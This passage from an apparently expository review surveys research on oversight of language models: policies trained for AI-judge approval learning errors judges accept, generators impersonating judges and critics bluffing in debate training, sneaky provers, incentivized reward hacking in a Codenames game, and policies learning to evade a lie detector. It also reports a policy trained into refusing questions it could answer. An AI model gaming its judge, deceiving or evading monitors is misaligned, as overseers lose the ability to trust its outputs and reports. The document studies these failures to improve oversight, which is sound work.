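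AUC also doesn't fully explain the differences between judges. The 3B Qwen judge and the 8B Llama judge had almost the same AUC against the 0.5B policy, 0.844 and 0.842, but their final fooled fractions were 0.82 and 0.67. Part of the reason may be that Wang measured AUC on the starting policy's errors, before the approval training, and two judges that handle those equally well can differ on the errors that training later produces. The policy also has to produce a flaw before training can reinforce it. In Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, the flaw that training exploited first always had the highest product of two rates, the starting policy's rate of producing it and the judge's rate of accepting it. The judge's acceptance rate alone identified that flaw in only 6 of 12 runs.

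Neither account includes the policy's skill at persuasion. The gap compares the judge's skill at judging with the policy's skill at solving, and the 1.5B policy may or may not have been better than the 0.5B policy at getting errors accepted. The 1.5B policy was slower than the 0.5B policy to fool the 3B Qwen judge and fooled it less, but with the 7B judge it looked faster at one threshold and no different at the other.

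The experiment also hardly tested the situation that most concerns oversight researchers, in which the judge is weaker than the policy. Only the 0.6B Qwen3 judge was smaller than its policy, and it solved almost as many problems as the policy did (58.5% compared with 61%). After training, the policy fooled this judge almost completely, but it did the same to the 1.5B Qwen judge, which was the same size as the policy.

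Approval training did not measurably improve the policies' answers. Judges accepted more answers after training in all 11 combinations where Wang recorded acceptance, but average accuracy on new problems never rose by more than 4 percentage points. With weak judges, accuracy fell sharply, in one case from 33% to 2%.

As a control, Wang trained both policies with the same method but rewarded correct answers. The 1.5B policy gained 5.4 points (interval 1.3 to 9.6), so the judges' rewards explain why it failed to improve under them. The 0.5B policy gained 2.2 points, but the interval included zero. It may have been unable to learn much in so short a run with any reward.

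Most of the wrong answers that the judges accepted contained ordinary mistakes. In one, the policy worked out that three people had drawn 5, 8 and 28 pictures but gave the total as 31 instead of 41, and the 7B judge accepted it. Among 220 such answers, the most common fault was a wrong plan for solving the problem, and the second most common was an arithmetic slip. These answers were usually shorter than the wrong answers the judges rejected, so the policies had not learned to hide errors in long answers.

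### Whether errors learned against one judge fool others

If each judge had different weaknesses, an overseer could catch an approval-trained policy by using a judge that was not involved in its training. Zhou (2026) tested this in *More Convincing, Not More Correct* with a policy that judged its own answers. A Qwen3 model with 4 billion parameters wrote four answers to each GSM8K problem, and training favoured the answers it accepted over those it rejected. The model had to answer without its usual reasoning, which kept its accuracy low.

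On test problems, the share of answers the judge accepted rose from 72% to 94%, while accuracy stayed at about 20%. Zhou then showed the answers to judges not used in training. The values of d′ here follow from the published acceptance rates.

| Judge | Wrong answers accepted, before → after | d′, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B (used in training) | 65% → 91% | 1.4 → 0.5 |
| Qwen3 8B | 59% → 83% | 1.4 → 0.6 |
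| Qwen3 14B | 57% → 77% | 1.4 → 0.8 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 76% → 92% | 1.2 → 0.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 48% → 57% | 0.7 → 0.2 |

Every judge, including those from other developers, became worse at telling right answers from wrong ones. The judge used in training still accepted about 96% of right answers, so the wrong answers had come to look more like right ones. Zhou measured each judge in a fixed state, and the policy's accuracy hardly changed. More errors therefore passed because the policy had become better at producing errors that judges accept, not because the competence gap or the judge's skill had changed.

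Requiring several judges to agree helped only partly. One panel accepted an answer only if the 4B Qwen, Llama and Gemma judges all accepted it. After training, it still accepted 55% of the wrong answers in the most favourable of three runs. When Zhou used the panel's verdict as the training reward, the share of wrong answers the panel accepted rose from 41% to 73%. The share accepted by the 14B judge, which had no part in that reward, also rose, from 56% to 85%.

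When Zhou repeated the experiment with a Gemma policy, the judge's approval rose without a gain in accuracy in three of five runs and did not rise in the other two. The effect depends on how often the policy is wrong. With normal reasoning, the 4B policy was right 84% of the time, and the judge's acceptance rate exceeded its accuracy by only 9 points after training, compared with 74 points in the main experiment.

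Wang found less transfer. The Llama 3B judge was hardly fooled when it rescored wrong answers that had passed the 1.5B Qwen judge. Its fooled fraction was 0.05 for one policy and −0.18 for the other. The negative value means that it accepted fewer of those answers than of the policy's original errors. For errors learned against the 3B and 7B Qwen judges, the fooled fraction was between 0.07 and 0.36, although some of the answers in the 7B sample were correct. A weak judge may put little pressure on a policy to make its errors convincing, so the errors don't fool other judges. One sign of this would have been more arithmetic slips under the weakest judge than under the strongest, but they were no more common.

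Yue and Vance (2026), in *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home*, found that most learned errors did not carry over to new questions. They trained models with 7 or 8 billion parameters to answer factual questions in a few words or say "I don't know". On the training questions, the judge used to train a policy accepted that policy's wrong answers 34 percentage points more often than other judges did. On new questions, the difference was 3 points, or 9% of the original effect. The share that carried over was 26% for wrong answers that every judge accepted and 67% for a reward that favoured long answers.

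The kind of output is a likely explanation for the different results. If a judge accepts the wrong capital for one country, the policy learns nothing it can use on a question about another, and an answer of a few words leaves no room for an argument. A solution to a word problem, however, has a form the policy can reuse. Zhou tested the policy on new problems, so the policy must have learned something more general than a list of accepted answers. Yue and Vance also used a penalty that kept the trained policy close to the original, which Wang did not.

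Errors that depend on something many judges overlook are the most likely to go undetected when the judge changes. A second judge can catch errors that only the first would miss, but adding judges with the same weakness gives little protection.

Stricter judging can also make a policy refuse questions it could answer correctly. Yue and Vance raised one judge's threshold until it accepted only 35% of answers. At that threshold, the judge rejected 11 of the 12 correct training answers about the capitals of former states, such as the Roman Empire. The Llama policy trained with this judge then refused 98% of the questions about such capitals that it had previously answered correctly. When the researchers prevented it from saying "I don't know", it still gave the right capital 94% of the time.

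A change of procedure worked much better for Zhou. When asked only to assess the answer in front of it, the 4B judge accepted nine in ten of the trained policy's wrong answers, even though it could solve 93% of these problems by itself and the policy's accuracy was about 20%. When told to recompute the problem before deciding, it still accepted 72%. When it had to write down its own final answer before comparing, it accepted 1.2%.

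This remedy works only if the judge can solve the problem and the answer is easy to compare. Zhou also tried it on programming problems, where a judge picked one program from 16 candidates. An 8B judge's acceptance rate exceeded the programs' true pass rate by 38 percentage points, and this gap fell to 23 points when the judge wrote its own solution first. With a 1.7B judge, whose own solutions were mostly wrong, the gap grew from 59 to 64 points.

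## Training a policy and its critic against each other

Training a critic alongside a policy is another way to keep the policy from exploiting its judge, because the critic can adapt as the policy's errors change. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) tested this on competition mathematics in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*. RLAIF, or reinforcement learning from AI feedback, is approval training with a model as the judge. Two years earlier, several of the same researchers had found that untrained debate gave judges little help on tasks with no hidden information. In the 2026 study, adding a trained critic kept the judge's verdicts reliable for much longer. But the critic, like the policy, earned its reward by swaying the judge, so it learned to persuade as well as to detect errors.

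Arnesen and colleagues had also trained a model by having it debate itself, but they assigned each debater an answer and measured the judge's accuracy. Kenton and colleagues let the policy choose its answer and measured how often that answer was right.

### One model in two roles

The policy was a version of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, and the judge was the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite. Each round of training went as follows:

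1. Acting as the generator, the policy reasoned privately about a problem and wrote a solution.
2. Acting as the critic, the same policy read the solution, reasoned privately again and wrote a critique.
3. The judge read the problem, the solution and the critique, and voted eight times on whether the final answer was correct.
4. The generator received the share of votes in its favour, r, and the critic received 1 − r. If the generator won six of the eight votes, it received 0.75 and the critic 0.25.
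5. Training made higher-scoring solutions and critiques more likely, while the judge stayed the same.

The judge could solve 66.7% of the held-out problems itself. The policy started slightly below that level but soon overtook the judge during training. These rewards did not depend on reference answers, which were used only to measure accuracy.

In a post also titled *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Brown-Cohen and Kenton explain that developers would discard the critic after training and keep only the generator's first answer. They compare the critic to a defence attorney who argues as forcefully as possible whatever the facts. On this view, it doesn't matter if the critic lies, as long as its attacks push the generator towards correct answers.

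### How well the judge holds up

Kenton and colleagues tracked the judge with the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC), which compares its verdicts with the truth. Let TP be the number of right answers accepted, TN wrong answers rejected, FP wrong answers accepted and FN right answers rejected. Then

MCC = (TP × TN − FP × FN) / √[(TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN)]

A perfect judge scores 1, and a judge whose verdicts have nothing to do with correctness scores 0. The formula is easier to interpret in terms of H and F, the shares of right and wrong answers that the judge accepts. If π is the share of answers that are right and q is the share that the judge accepts, the same quantity is

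MCC = (H − F) × √[π(1 − π) / (q(1 − q))]

The earlier judge, who accepts 90% of right answers and 20% of wrong ones, has an MCC of 0.70 when half of the answers are right. The MCC falls to 0.64 in the earlier example of a more lenient judge and to 0.57 in the example of better-hidden flaws, so a falling MCC isn't enough to tell whether the judge has become more lenient or the flaws are better hidden. It also falls if a critic persuades the judge to reject right answers, an error that the false acceptance rate doesn't measure.

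In the relevant range, MCC depends only weakly on the policy's accuracy. If accuracy rises from 65% to 75% while H and F stay the same, this judge's MCC falls from 0.70 to 0.68.

### Accuracy with and without a critic

Without a critic, the generator's reward kept rising while the judge's MCC steadily fell. The generator's accuracy rose at first and then declined. The judge had not changed, so the solutions must have become harder for it to judge. The competence gap doesn't explain the later part of the fall in MCC, because the generator's answers were getting worse by then, which should have narrowed the gap.

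The generator's methods were crude. By 30% of the way through training, about 90% of its solutions contained remarks impersonating the judge or the critic. In one published example, the problem asks in how many orders a secretary might type the letters left after lunch. The generator assumed that the ninth letter would always be typed first, although it might arrive later or already have been typed. It reached the wrong answer, 128, then added invented endorsements, including "Bob can't find flaws" (Bob is the critic's name in the prompts). The judge accepted the solution, even though its own summary put the ninth letter last. During training, the judge's written verdicts also shrank from about 3,000 words to 500.

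With a critic, the judge's MCC held steady for much longer, and accuracy leveled off near its peak instead of collapsing. The generator stopped impersonating the other participants, but it still took unjustified shortcuts and occasionally declared a problem flawed.

| Source of the generator's reward | Peak accuracy on held-out problems |
|---|---|
| Judge alone | 72.6% |
| Judge with critic | 74.7% |
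| Verified answers | 77.3% |

Training on verified answers gives a rough upper limit. The share of the gap that the critic recovered is

(74.7 − 72.6) / (77.3 − 72.6) = 2.1 / 4.7 ≈ 45%

This percentage is uncertain because the top figure comes from a single training run. If its peak had been one point higher or lower, the recovered share would have been 37% or 57%, respectively. Kenton and colleagues put the probability that the critic really raised peak accuracy at 99.87%, but acknowledge that this is overconfident because they treated several answers to the same problem as independent.

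The critic's practical benefit is also greater than the peak accuracies show. Finding the peak requires correct answers, and a developer who had those would not need the judge. Without them, the developer might keep training long after accuracy had started to fall, and the critic greatly reduced the resulting loss of accuracy.

Kenton and colleagues cut the learning rate to a quarter to keep training stable with two roles, and only half of each batch trained the generator. Some of the delay in exploiting the judge might therefore come from slower learning rather than from the critic. A run without a critic at the same lower rate would help separate the two explanations.

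### A critic rewarded for winning

A critic can win votes by exposing a wrong answer or by making the judge doubt a right one. When the generator is right 75% of the time, a critic that wins only against wrong answers receives at most 0.25 on average. Anything above that must come from right answers that the judge rejects. As the generator improves, the critic can therefore gain less from honest criticism and more from misleading the judge.

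In preliminary runs without word limits, the critiques grew much longer, and the critic won on almost every problem because the judge favoured long arguments. Brown-Cohen and Kenton report that the generator's accuracy then collapsed.

The likely reason is that the rewards no longer distinguished right answers from wrong ones. Since the reward is a share of votes,

average reward advantage of a right answer = H − F

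If the critic accepts 90% of right answers and 20% of wrong ones, and each acceptance earns a reward of 1, a right answer earns 0.7 more than a wrong one on average. If the critic pushes both rates close to zero, the generator has almost nothing left to learn from, and any remaining differences in reward may reflect style or noise.

Kenton and colleagues tried limiting the critique to 50, 100 and 150 words. They enforced each limit through the prompt and a penalty that grew as the critique went further over the limit. They did not limit the critic's private reasoning. Accuracy was similar in all three settings. At 150 words, the critic became more aggressive, using bold text and emphatic language, and occasionally dominated the game, but the generator's accuracy stayed stable.

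Limits that restrain empty rhetoric can also suppress a valid objection, because a subtle error may take more than 150 words to explain to a weaker judge. Kenton and colleagues think a critic will probably exploit the judge unless developers restrict it somehow.

Instructing the critic to be honest made no lasting difference. One prompt told it to confirm correct solutions and object only to errors that changed the answer, while another asked for the strongest possible case against the solution. Early in training the critic often conceded, but by the end it rarely did under either prompt. Some of its objections identified steps the generator had skipped. Others were quibbles about the problem's wording, such as whether a number should be real or complex, and seldom won a majority of the votes.

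A separate experiment suggests that the critic could have detected more than it managed to convey to the judge. Kenton and colleagues froze the generator and trained the critic using correct labels. The critic learned to classify solutions reasonably well when it was rewarded for correct classifications, but improved only slowly when it was rewarded for convincing the judge of the correct verdict.

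The two rewards measure different things, so their sizes can't be compared directly. The second task also required the critic to defend right answers, which ordinary debate training does not. But the result suggests that a critic can classify answers better than the judge, the condition Elasky and colleagues set, and still fail to convince the judge of the truth. Kenton and colleagues suggest that the judge's votes may be too noisy to learn from, or that the judge may not change its answer readily enough.

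### A weaker judge and a rebuttal

To test how much depends on the judge, Kenton and colleagues turned off its step-by-step reasoning and limited its verdicts to fewer than 50 words, which made it unlikely to solve the problems by itself. They then compared training without a critic, with a critique, and with a critique followed by the generator's rebuttal.

The judge's MCC stayed highest with the rebuttal and was lowest without a critic, and accuracy followed the same order. With the rebuttal, the generator was almost as accurate as it had been with the standard judge and only a critique. In preliminary runs, a rebuttal had not helped the standard judge, probably because a critique alone already kept its verdicts reliable.

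The arguments themselves were less encouraging. With the weakened judge, the critic mostly bluffed, inventing quotations from the solution or falsely claiming that the generator had misread the problem. These bluffs easily swayed the judge. The generator's rebuttals used capital letters and accusations, but the judge still focused more on the mathematics when it saw a rebuttal.

A rebuttal may help because it gives the judge something specific to check against the solution. In one published debate, the critic told the judge to examine a derivative but named no error. The generator restated the derivative and explained its sign, and the judge correctly accepted the answer. The judge might have accepted it without the rebuttal, but the comparison between training runs suggests that rebuttals helped overall.

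### Generators told to give wrong answers

Kenton and colleagues also instructed the generator to hide a subtle mistake in its solution and give a wrong final answer. At first it followed these instructions, though often clumsily. Some solutions jumped to answers that their calculations did not support, and one included the remark "Wait, I was supposed to give a wrong answer".

Accuracy started much lower than usual, but training overrode the instruction and raised accuracy to a similar peak, with or without a critic. With the standard judge, the critic again kept the judge's verdicts reliable for longer.

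This experiment tested whether the reward could overcome a prompt. The generator was rewarded only for winning votes, not for obeying the prompt, and correct solutions won votes more easily. If a judge accepts 90% of right answers and 20% of wrong ones, switching from wrong answers to right ones raises the average reward from 0.2 to 0.9. A policy whose wrong answers already passed 90% of the time would have no such incentive. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about a policy skilled at deception, and Kenton and colleagues call it a relatively mild test.

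In another run with the weakened judge, the critic also had instructions to mislead. It kept inventing arithmetic errors throughout training, and the judge made more mistakes than it did with an ordinary critic. The generator's accuracy still improved by a similar amount, perhaps because the judge favoured right answers often enough to give a useful reward.

### Why similar experiments disagree

Kenton and colleagues discuss a concurrent experiment with a less favourable result, in which another team trained a Qwen3-30B model to propose and criticize solutions to competition problems from the MATH dataset. The proposer became more accurate, but the critic learned to exploit the judge with spurious objections.

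The judge in the main runs was Llama 3.1 8B. In the longer of two protocols, the judge's agreement with the truth dropped sharply after about 50 training steps, mainly because it rejected more correct answers. The critic sometimes called a solution correct in its first critique and then called it incorrect in the final turn, when the proposer could no longer reply.

A policy can keep improving under a judge that rejects most right answers. Suppose the judge accepts 30% of right answers and 5% of wrong ones. If each accepted answer earns a reward of 1, right answers earn 0.25 more on average than wrong ones, so training favours them. Both experiments showed that a critic could improve the policy's answers, but their results differ on whether the judge stays reliable as this happens.

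Kenton and colleagues think the difference may lie in the task. The Qwen model could already solve most of the problems, and they believe this is why the other team limited the model's reasoning to 768 tokens. The model also had little left to learn about criticizing and judging solutions. Their own policy had more room to improve in both roles and could reason at greater length.

The word limits seem a more likely explanation for the critic's behaviour. The Qwen critic could write several times more than 150 words, and Kenton and colleagues saw a similar failure when they set no limit. The judge's quality probably mattered too. The same behaviour developed more slowly when the Qwen team used a stronger judge, and the weakened Gemini judge also fell for bluffs. Brown-Cohen and Kenton point out that speaking last gives the critic an advantage, but this can't be the whole explanation because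 their critic also spoke last in the main experiment.

Researchers also disagree about whether the critic needs training at all. In 2026, Arcadia Alignment, a research group, used best-of-N selection as a cheaper substitute for training. Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote 50 solutions to each of 28 problems and 50 critiques of each solution. The problems covered programming, visual puzzles and formal proofs in the Lean language. A weaker model scored every pairing of solution and critique, so the researchers could vary the selection pressure on both.

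If N solutions are ranked by score from 1 (lowest) to N (highest), and a policy draws n of them with replacement and submits the best, the chance that it submits the solution ranked k is

(k/N)ⁿ − ((k − 1)/N)ⁿ

With 50 solutions and ten draws, the chance of submitting the top-ranked solution is about 18%, compared with 2% for a random choice. The researchers applied the same formula in reverse to critiques, so stronger selection favoured the critiques that most reduced the judge's confidence.

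Without a critic, selecting more strongly for the judge's approval made the submitted programs less accurate but raised accuracy on the visual puzzles by about 20 percentage points. Adding a critic prevented the decline in programming accuracy even when its critiques were not selected, and selecting the most damaging critiques brought almost no further improvement on average. Adding a rebuttal improved accuracy on the programs and puzzles but reduced it on the proofs.

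Kenton and colleagues found the opposite in preliminary runs, where critics that did not learn alongside the generator were no better than no critic at all. This may be because best-of-N works on each problem separately, whereas training can teach a generator tricks that work on many problems and defeat a fixed critic. Persuasive tricks seem to transfer well to new problems. In Kenton and colleagues' runs, the gap in reward between training problems and new ones was much smaller with a model judge than with verified answers, and shrinking the training set made this contrast stronger. They infer that a policy's skill at convincing a judge can generalize better than its skill at mathematics.

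Arcadia Alignment's debaters also had no private reasoning. Its critics often listed several false flaws before finding a real one, by which point the judge had reason to distrust them. The judge mainly gave one-word verdicts, although letting it reason on the programming problems changed little. Arcadia Alignment considers the evidence on optimizing critics inconclusive, partly because stronger selection from a fixed pool makes the estimates noisier.

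The effect of stronger selection also varied across the ten programming problems. It helped on five because it favoured critiques with numerical counterexamples. It made the result worse on another, where even the strongest critic could not find such a counterexample.

One of the successful critiques shows that persuasion and detection can be only loosely connected. The program used a wrong formula for the average number of random moves needed to visit every point of a branching tree. An ordinary critique tried several small cases, concluded that the formula was right for them, and left the judge 59% confident in the program. The selected critique claimed that for a tree with two branches of length one, the answer was 4 and the formula gave 6. The judge's confidence fell to zero. The correct answer is 5, because the first move reaches one end and getting from there to the other end takes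 four more moves on average. The critic had found an input on which the program failed, but the judge believed the critic's wrong answer for that input.

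## Policies rewarded for deception that goes undetected

Kenton and colleagues told their generator to give wrong answers, but training overrode the instruction because right answers still won more votes. A tougher test rewards the policy most for wrong outputs that the overseer accepts.

### Measuring an overseer at its worst

A judge can reject far fewer errors from a policy that has learned which ones pass than its average rejection rate on ordinary errors suggests. An evaluator can measure the drop by training a second policy to defeat the judge and then measuring the rejection rate again. AI safety researchers call this meta-level adversarial evaluation. It differs from ordinary adversarial testing because it looks for models that make the oversight fail, rather than inputs on which a model fails.

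One way to train such a policy is to score each output twice, once with the overseer and once with a more reliable source that would be too slow or expensive for routine use:

reward = α × overseer's score − (1 − α) × true score

With α at 1, this is ordinary approval training. Lower values reward the policy more for being wrong. If both scores are either 1 or 0, a policy that is always right earns αH − (1 − α) on average, and a policy that is always wrong earns αF. Being wrong pays better when

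H − F < (1 − α) / α

If a judge accepts 90% of right answers and 20% of wrong ones, the policy turns to wrong answers once α falls below about 0.59. If the policy learns to write errors that the judge accepts 80% of the time, that threshold rises to about 0.91. Oversight is then weaker, because the policy needs less encouragement to give wrong answers.

The evaluator then finds the policy with the lowest true score among those the overseer scores about as high as normally trained policies. The overseer cannot rule out a policy as bad as this one.

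All this requires another way of knowing the truth. The evaluator can check answers more carefully than would be practical during training. It can also hide information from the overseer, for instance by asking for forecasts of past events and withholding everything after a cutoff date. Where nobody knows the answer, the evaluator can train two policies to contradict each other while both satisfy the overseer. If this works, at least one of them is getting wrong answers accepted. Failure doesn't rule out the problem, because the overseer may be pushing both policies towards the same wrong answer.

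A failed attack is weak evidence that the oversight works if the attacker was unskilled, or if a misaligned model held back during the test so it could exploit a weakness later. When the overseer includes AI critics, they might collude with the policy, which makes it harder to define what the test should measure.

### Helpful and sneaky provers

Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, trained a judge (the "verifier") against deceptive policies ("provers") over several rounds, using grade-school math problems with known answers. Both came from OpenAI's GPT-4 family, which is now old, and in the main experiment the verifier had about a thousandth of the prover's pretraining compute.

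One model played two kinds of prover, depending on its prompt. The helpful prover was supposed to write right solutions that convinced the verifier, and the sneaky prover was supposed to write wrong ones that did. Let V′ be the verifier's score for a solution minus the average score of the prover's solutions to the same problem in the same role. The rewards were then:

| Role and verifier's score | Right solution | Wrong solution |
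|---|---|---|
| Helpful, above average | +V′ | −V′ |
| Sneaky, above average | −V′ | +V′ |
| Either role, average or below | −1 | −1 |

The sneaky prover gets a reward of 0.5 for a wrong solution that scores 0.5 above average, and −0.5 for a correct solution with the same score. An unconvincing solution gets −1 in either role, so correctness affects the reward only if the solution convinces the verifier.

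Each round began with a fresh copy of the verifier, which learned to score correct solutions above incorrect ones. It trained on equal numbers of each, taken from the initial prover and the provers of earlier rounds. A fresh copy of the prover then trained against this verifier, which no longer changed.

Kirchner and colleagues analyze an idealized version of the game in which the verifier commits first and the prover responds. They prove that this game has a stable outcome exactly when the helpful prover can always give correct solutions that the verifier accepts, while the verifier rejects every wrong solution that any prover could write. The proof assumes that provers can produce any solution, and it doesn't guarantee that training real language models will reach this outcome.

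In OpenAI's *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of language model outputs* (2024), the sneaky prover needed more training each round to find convincing errors. Errors that fooled one verifier no longer convinced the next, because the next had been trained on them.

The two roles shared one set of weights, so interference between them might have caused the slowdown. To check, Kirchner and colleagues trained separate provers that only attacked, using three different rewards. These provers also generally needed more steps to succeed against later verifiers. When the verifier had a hundredth of the prover's compute, no attack after the first round succeeded within 8,000 steps. When it had a thousandth, two of the three attacks kept succeeding until round 4.

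Detection improved because the verifier had learned from deceptive solutions with correct labels, and an overseer often lacks such labels. The competence gap can't explain the improvement, because the prover and verifier started every round from the same two models and only the verifier's training examples had changed.

Verifier size had a less consistent effect. Larger verifiers were generally harder to exploit, but one as large as the prover did not become more robust from round to round. Kirchner and colleagues suspect that a prover can more easily anticipate the mistakes of a verifier similar to itself. A verifier with a ten-thousandth of the prover's compute made training unstable. They did not tune the training settings for each size, so poor settings might explain either failure.

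The prover's reward also affected what the verifier could learn. A version that put correctness ahead of persuasion worked worse, probably because the helpful and sneaky provers developed different styles, so a verifier could separate right from wrong solutions by style without finding errors. In another version, the prover was not assigned a helpful or sneaky role and earned only the verifier's score, as in approval training. Verifiers trained on its errors stayed reliable for longer against the same kind of prover, but they did not consistently do better against sneaky ones.

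### What time-limited people could detect

Kirchner and colleagues also asked whether solutions that a small verifier could check were easier for people to check. In the main study, 75 contractors had 45 seconds to judge each solution. The analysis excluded four contractors whose verdicts were no better than chance and covered 15,983 judgments. Over the rounds, people became faster and more accurate at judging the helpful prover's solutions, and by the end they did as well as they had with the initial model's solutions.

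A prover trained only for correctness solved more problems, but people made nearly twice as many mistakes judging its solutions, by OpenAI's count. Its solutions eventually became unintelligible, even though it was never rewarded for deception. The helpful prover got only about half of that gain in accuracy, a shortfall that Kirchner and colleagues call a legibility tax. In *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, Kim and Lee (2026) propose avoiding the tax by training one model to solve problems and another to rewrite its solutions in a form that is easier to check.

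People became less accurate at judging the sneaky prover's solutions over the rounds, although they still judged a fairly high share correctly. GPT-4's ratings showed a similar trend. It still found a clear flaw somewhere in the wrong solutions, but it rated the rest of each solution as increasingly sound. As the prover and verifier trained, the verifier became harder to fool, but people, who had no such training, caught fewer of the errors meant to fool it.

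The evidence about people is weak, however. It comes from a pilot study in which ten contractors had one minute per solution and saw the rounds in order over about a month. Kirchner and colleagues warn that practice or fatigue may have affected the results. Fatigue is the more worrying explanation, because practice should have raised accuracy in later rounds. Since the sneaky prover's solutions were mostly meant to be wrong, accuracy could also have fallen because people became more lenient rather than worse at telling correct solutions from incorrect ones.

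### A flawed overseer and a better one

Another experiment used a simplified version of the word game Codenames to test several oversight methods against the same incentive to deceive. The policy, a Llama 2 model with 7 billion parameters, received six good words and four bad ones and gave a one-word clue. A fixed guesser then picked words in order of their similarity to the clue, stopping at the first bad one. The true score was the number of good words it picked.

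The overseers were short programs with deliberate flaws. A negligent overseer ignored two of the four bad words, and a biased one underestimated how similar two of them were to the clue. The researchers compared three arrangements:

- The overseer estimated the score alone.
- In consultancy, the policy listed the good words it expected the guesser to pick, and the overseer decided whether the list was right.
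- With a critic, a second model trained alongside the policy named bad words that it claimed the guesser would pick before one of the listed words. The overseer only had to decide whether any of these objections was valid.

The researchers then added what they call incentivized reward hacking, in which the policy earned extra reward when the flawed overseer rated its clue higher than a reference overseer did. If the two overseers agreed, the reward stayed the same, so a policy facing a sound overseer gained nothing by giving worse clues. Each cell below gives the result without the extra incentive and then with it.

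| Overseer | Arrangement | True score | Overseer's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negligent | Alone | 2.78 → 1.73 | 43% → 25% |
| Negligent | Consultancy | 2.70 → 2.35 | 71% → 67% |
| Negligent | With critic | 2.95 → 2.87 | 91% → 91% |
| Biased | Alone | 2.69 → 1.46 | 41% → 22% |
| Biased | Consultancy | 2.76 → 2.38 | 71% → 65% |
| Biased | With critic | 2.60 → 2.40 | 72% → 65% |

The accuracy figures can be compared only within a row or between similar tasks, because the lone overseer estimated a score while the others gave a yes-or-no verdict.

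The true scores in all six rows are close together without the incentive and further apart with it, so a developer who saw only the runs without it might conclude that the arrangement hardly matters. For the negligent overseer working alone, the incentive lowered the true score by more than a third, while the overseer's own estimate fell only from 4.22 to 4.00. The model and the overseer were the same in both runs, so the change in the policy's reward caused the fall, not a wider competence gap.

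The critic fixed the overseer's negligence by pointing out bad words the overseer would have ignored. It could not correct the bias, because the overseer still misjudged the similarities when checking the critic's objections.

The trained policy also made the biased overseer look safer than it was. When the researchers replaced the policy with a search that sampled eight clues and kept the one with the highest reward, the incentive cut the biased overseer's true score with a critic from 2.25 to 1.16. The negligent overseer with a critic scored 3.07 with or without the incentive.

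The critic also had an unusual advantage in this game, because its best objection always named the bad word that determined the true score. It therefore had little opportunity to use the bluffs that swayed judges in competition mathematics, and only the policy had an incentive to deceive.

### Training with a lie detector

A lie detector can expose deception that people miss, but training on its verdicts might only teach the policy to avoid being caught. Cundy and Gleave (2025) found in *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion* that such training can either make a policy honest or teach it to evade the detector.

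The dataset contains about 65,000 conversations. Each includes facts given to an assistant, a user's question and two possible replies, one truthful and one that contradicts the facts. In one example, a chief financial officer asks about rumours of a problem with an app. According to a log, the app recommended unsuitable content to children, but in the deceptive reply the assistant denies that anything unusual happened.

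The detector was a simple classifier that took the internal activations of Llama 3.1 8B as input. Cundy and Gleave trained it on 5% of the conversations, using correct labels. On the rest, its AUC was 0.993, or a d′ of about 3.5 under the usual assumptions.

*Peril and Potentials of Training with Lie Detectors* (Cundy, 2025) simulated two kinds of human labeller. If the lie detector flagged a reply, an expensive labeller reviewed it and penalized any lie. Otherwise, a cheap labeller judged it and preferred lies to the truth. A truthful reply was worth 1, an undetected lie 2 and a detected lie −1. Cundy emphasizes that the detector affected the policy only through these preference labels and was not part of the reward during reinforcement learning.

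Let t be the detector's true positive rate, the share of ordinary lies that it flags. A policy that lies without knowing which lies will pass earns on average

2(1 − t) − t = 2 − 3t

This is less than the 1 it would earn for the truth whenever t is above one third. A detector that flags 57% of ordinary lies should therefore be good enough, because the average lie earns only 0.29. But a policy trained with one lied in 93% of its replies:

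| Training algorithm | Detector's true positive rate | Deceptive replies |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 95% | 8% |
| GRPO | 57% | 93% |
| DPO | 82% | 15% |

Lying earns more reward than honesty only if more than two thirds of the lies go undetected, and the detector used in training would have missed only 43% of ordinary lies. The policy must have learned to produce lies that the detector missed more often, and the detector did miss nearly all of them. The detection rate on ordinary lies badly overstated the protection against a policy trained this way.

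#### The training algorithm

GRPO is a reinforcement learning algorithm in which the policy writes several replies to each prompt and learns from their rewards, which come from a reward model trained on the preference labels. The policy can thus try many lies and learn which ones score well. With GRPO, the deception rate jumped to more than 85% once the true positive rate fell below roughly 70% to 75%.

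DPO learns directly from fixed pairs of preferred and rejected replies, so the policy never generates its own replies during training. Its deception rate stayed below 25% at realistic detection rates and rose gradually as the detector got worse. Cundy and Gleave suggest that the policy learned to lie more because the labels increasingly favoured lies, but could not learn to tailor its lies to the detector.

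#### The penalty for departing from the original model

GRPO maximized

reward − β × D_KL

where D_KL measures how far the policy's output probabilities have moved from those of a reference model. Here the reference model was a version of Llama that rarely lied, so a larger β kept the policy closer to honest behaviour.

When the detector's true positive rate was about 70%, the outcome depended largely on this penalty. About 90% of replies were undetected lies when β was below 0.05, and the deception rate fell towards zero as β increased. At a true positive rate of about 90%, β mattered much less. β made no significant difference to DPO. The penalty would presumably help little if the reference model were itself deceptive. Cundy and Gleave also note that developers now often use very low values of β when training reasoning models.

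#### Why accurate detectors worked

An accurate detector leaves few undetected lies in the training data. The reward model therefore had few examples from which to learn what distinguished these lies, and it could not guide the policy towards producing them. The policy may have stayed honest because training did not teach it how to deceive successfully, not because successful deception was impossible.

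Cundy and Gleave's results with a better reward model support this explanation. When they trained the reward model on exact rewards instead of noisier preferences, they estimated that the detector's true positive rate had to exceed about 75% for policies to become honest, compared with about 60% for the standard reward model. More capable models may also learn from fewer examples, which would raise the threshold further. But policies with 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters showed no clear trend, and all three had low deception rates when the detector caught more than 90% of lies.

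To catch more than 99% of lies, the detector had to flag over 10% of truthful replies, each of which would need an expensive review. A cheaper version skipped the review and treated the detector's flag as the final verdict. Preliminary results were similar for true positive rates between 50% and 90%, but deception increased again above 90%. Cundy and Gleave suspect that the false alarms gave the reward model extra information about the detector.

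Many replies from the policy that lied 93% of the time scored well above truthful replies, though still below the detector's threshold. A lower threshold would have caught them but caused more false alarms. Cundy and Gleave recommend keeping a separate monitor out of training to check whether a policy has adapted to the detector.

The exact thresholds probably depend on the dataset and the simulated labellers. GPT-4o classified the replies as deceptive or not and agreed with human labels 91% of the time, so small differences between the low rates mean little. The jump from 8% to 93% is far too large to be explained by labelling errors.

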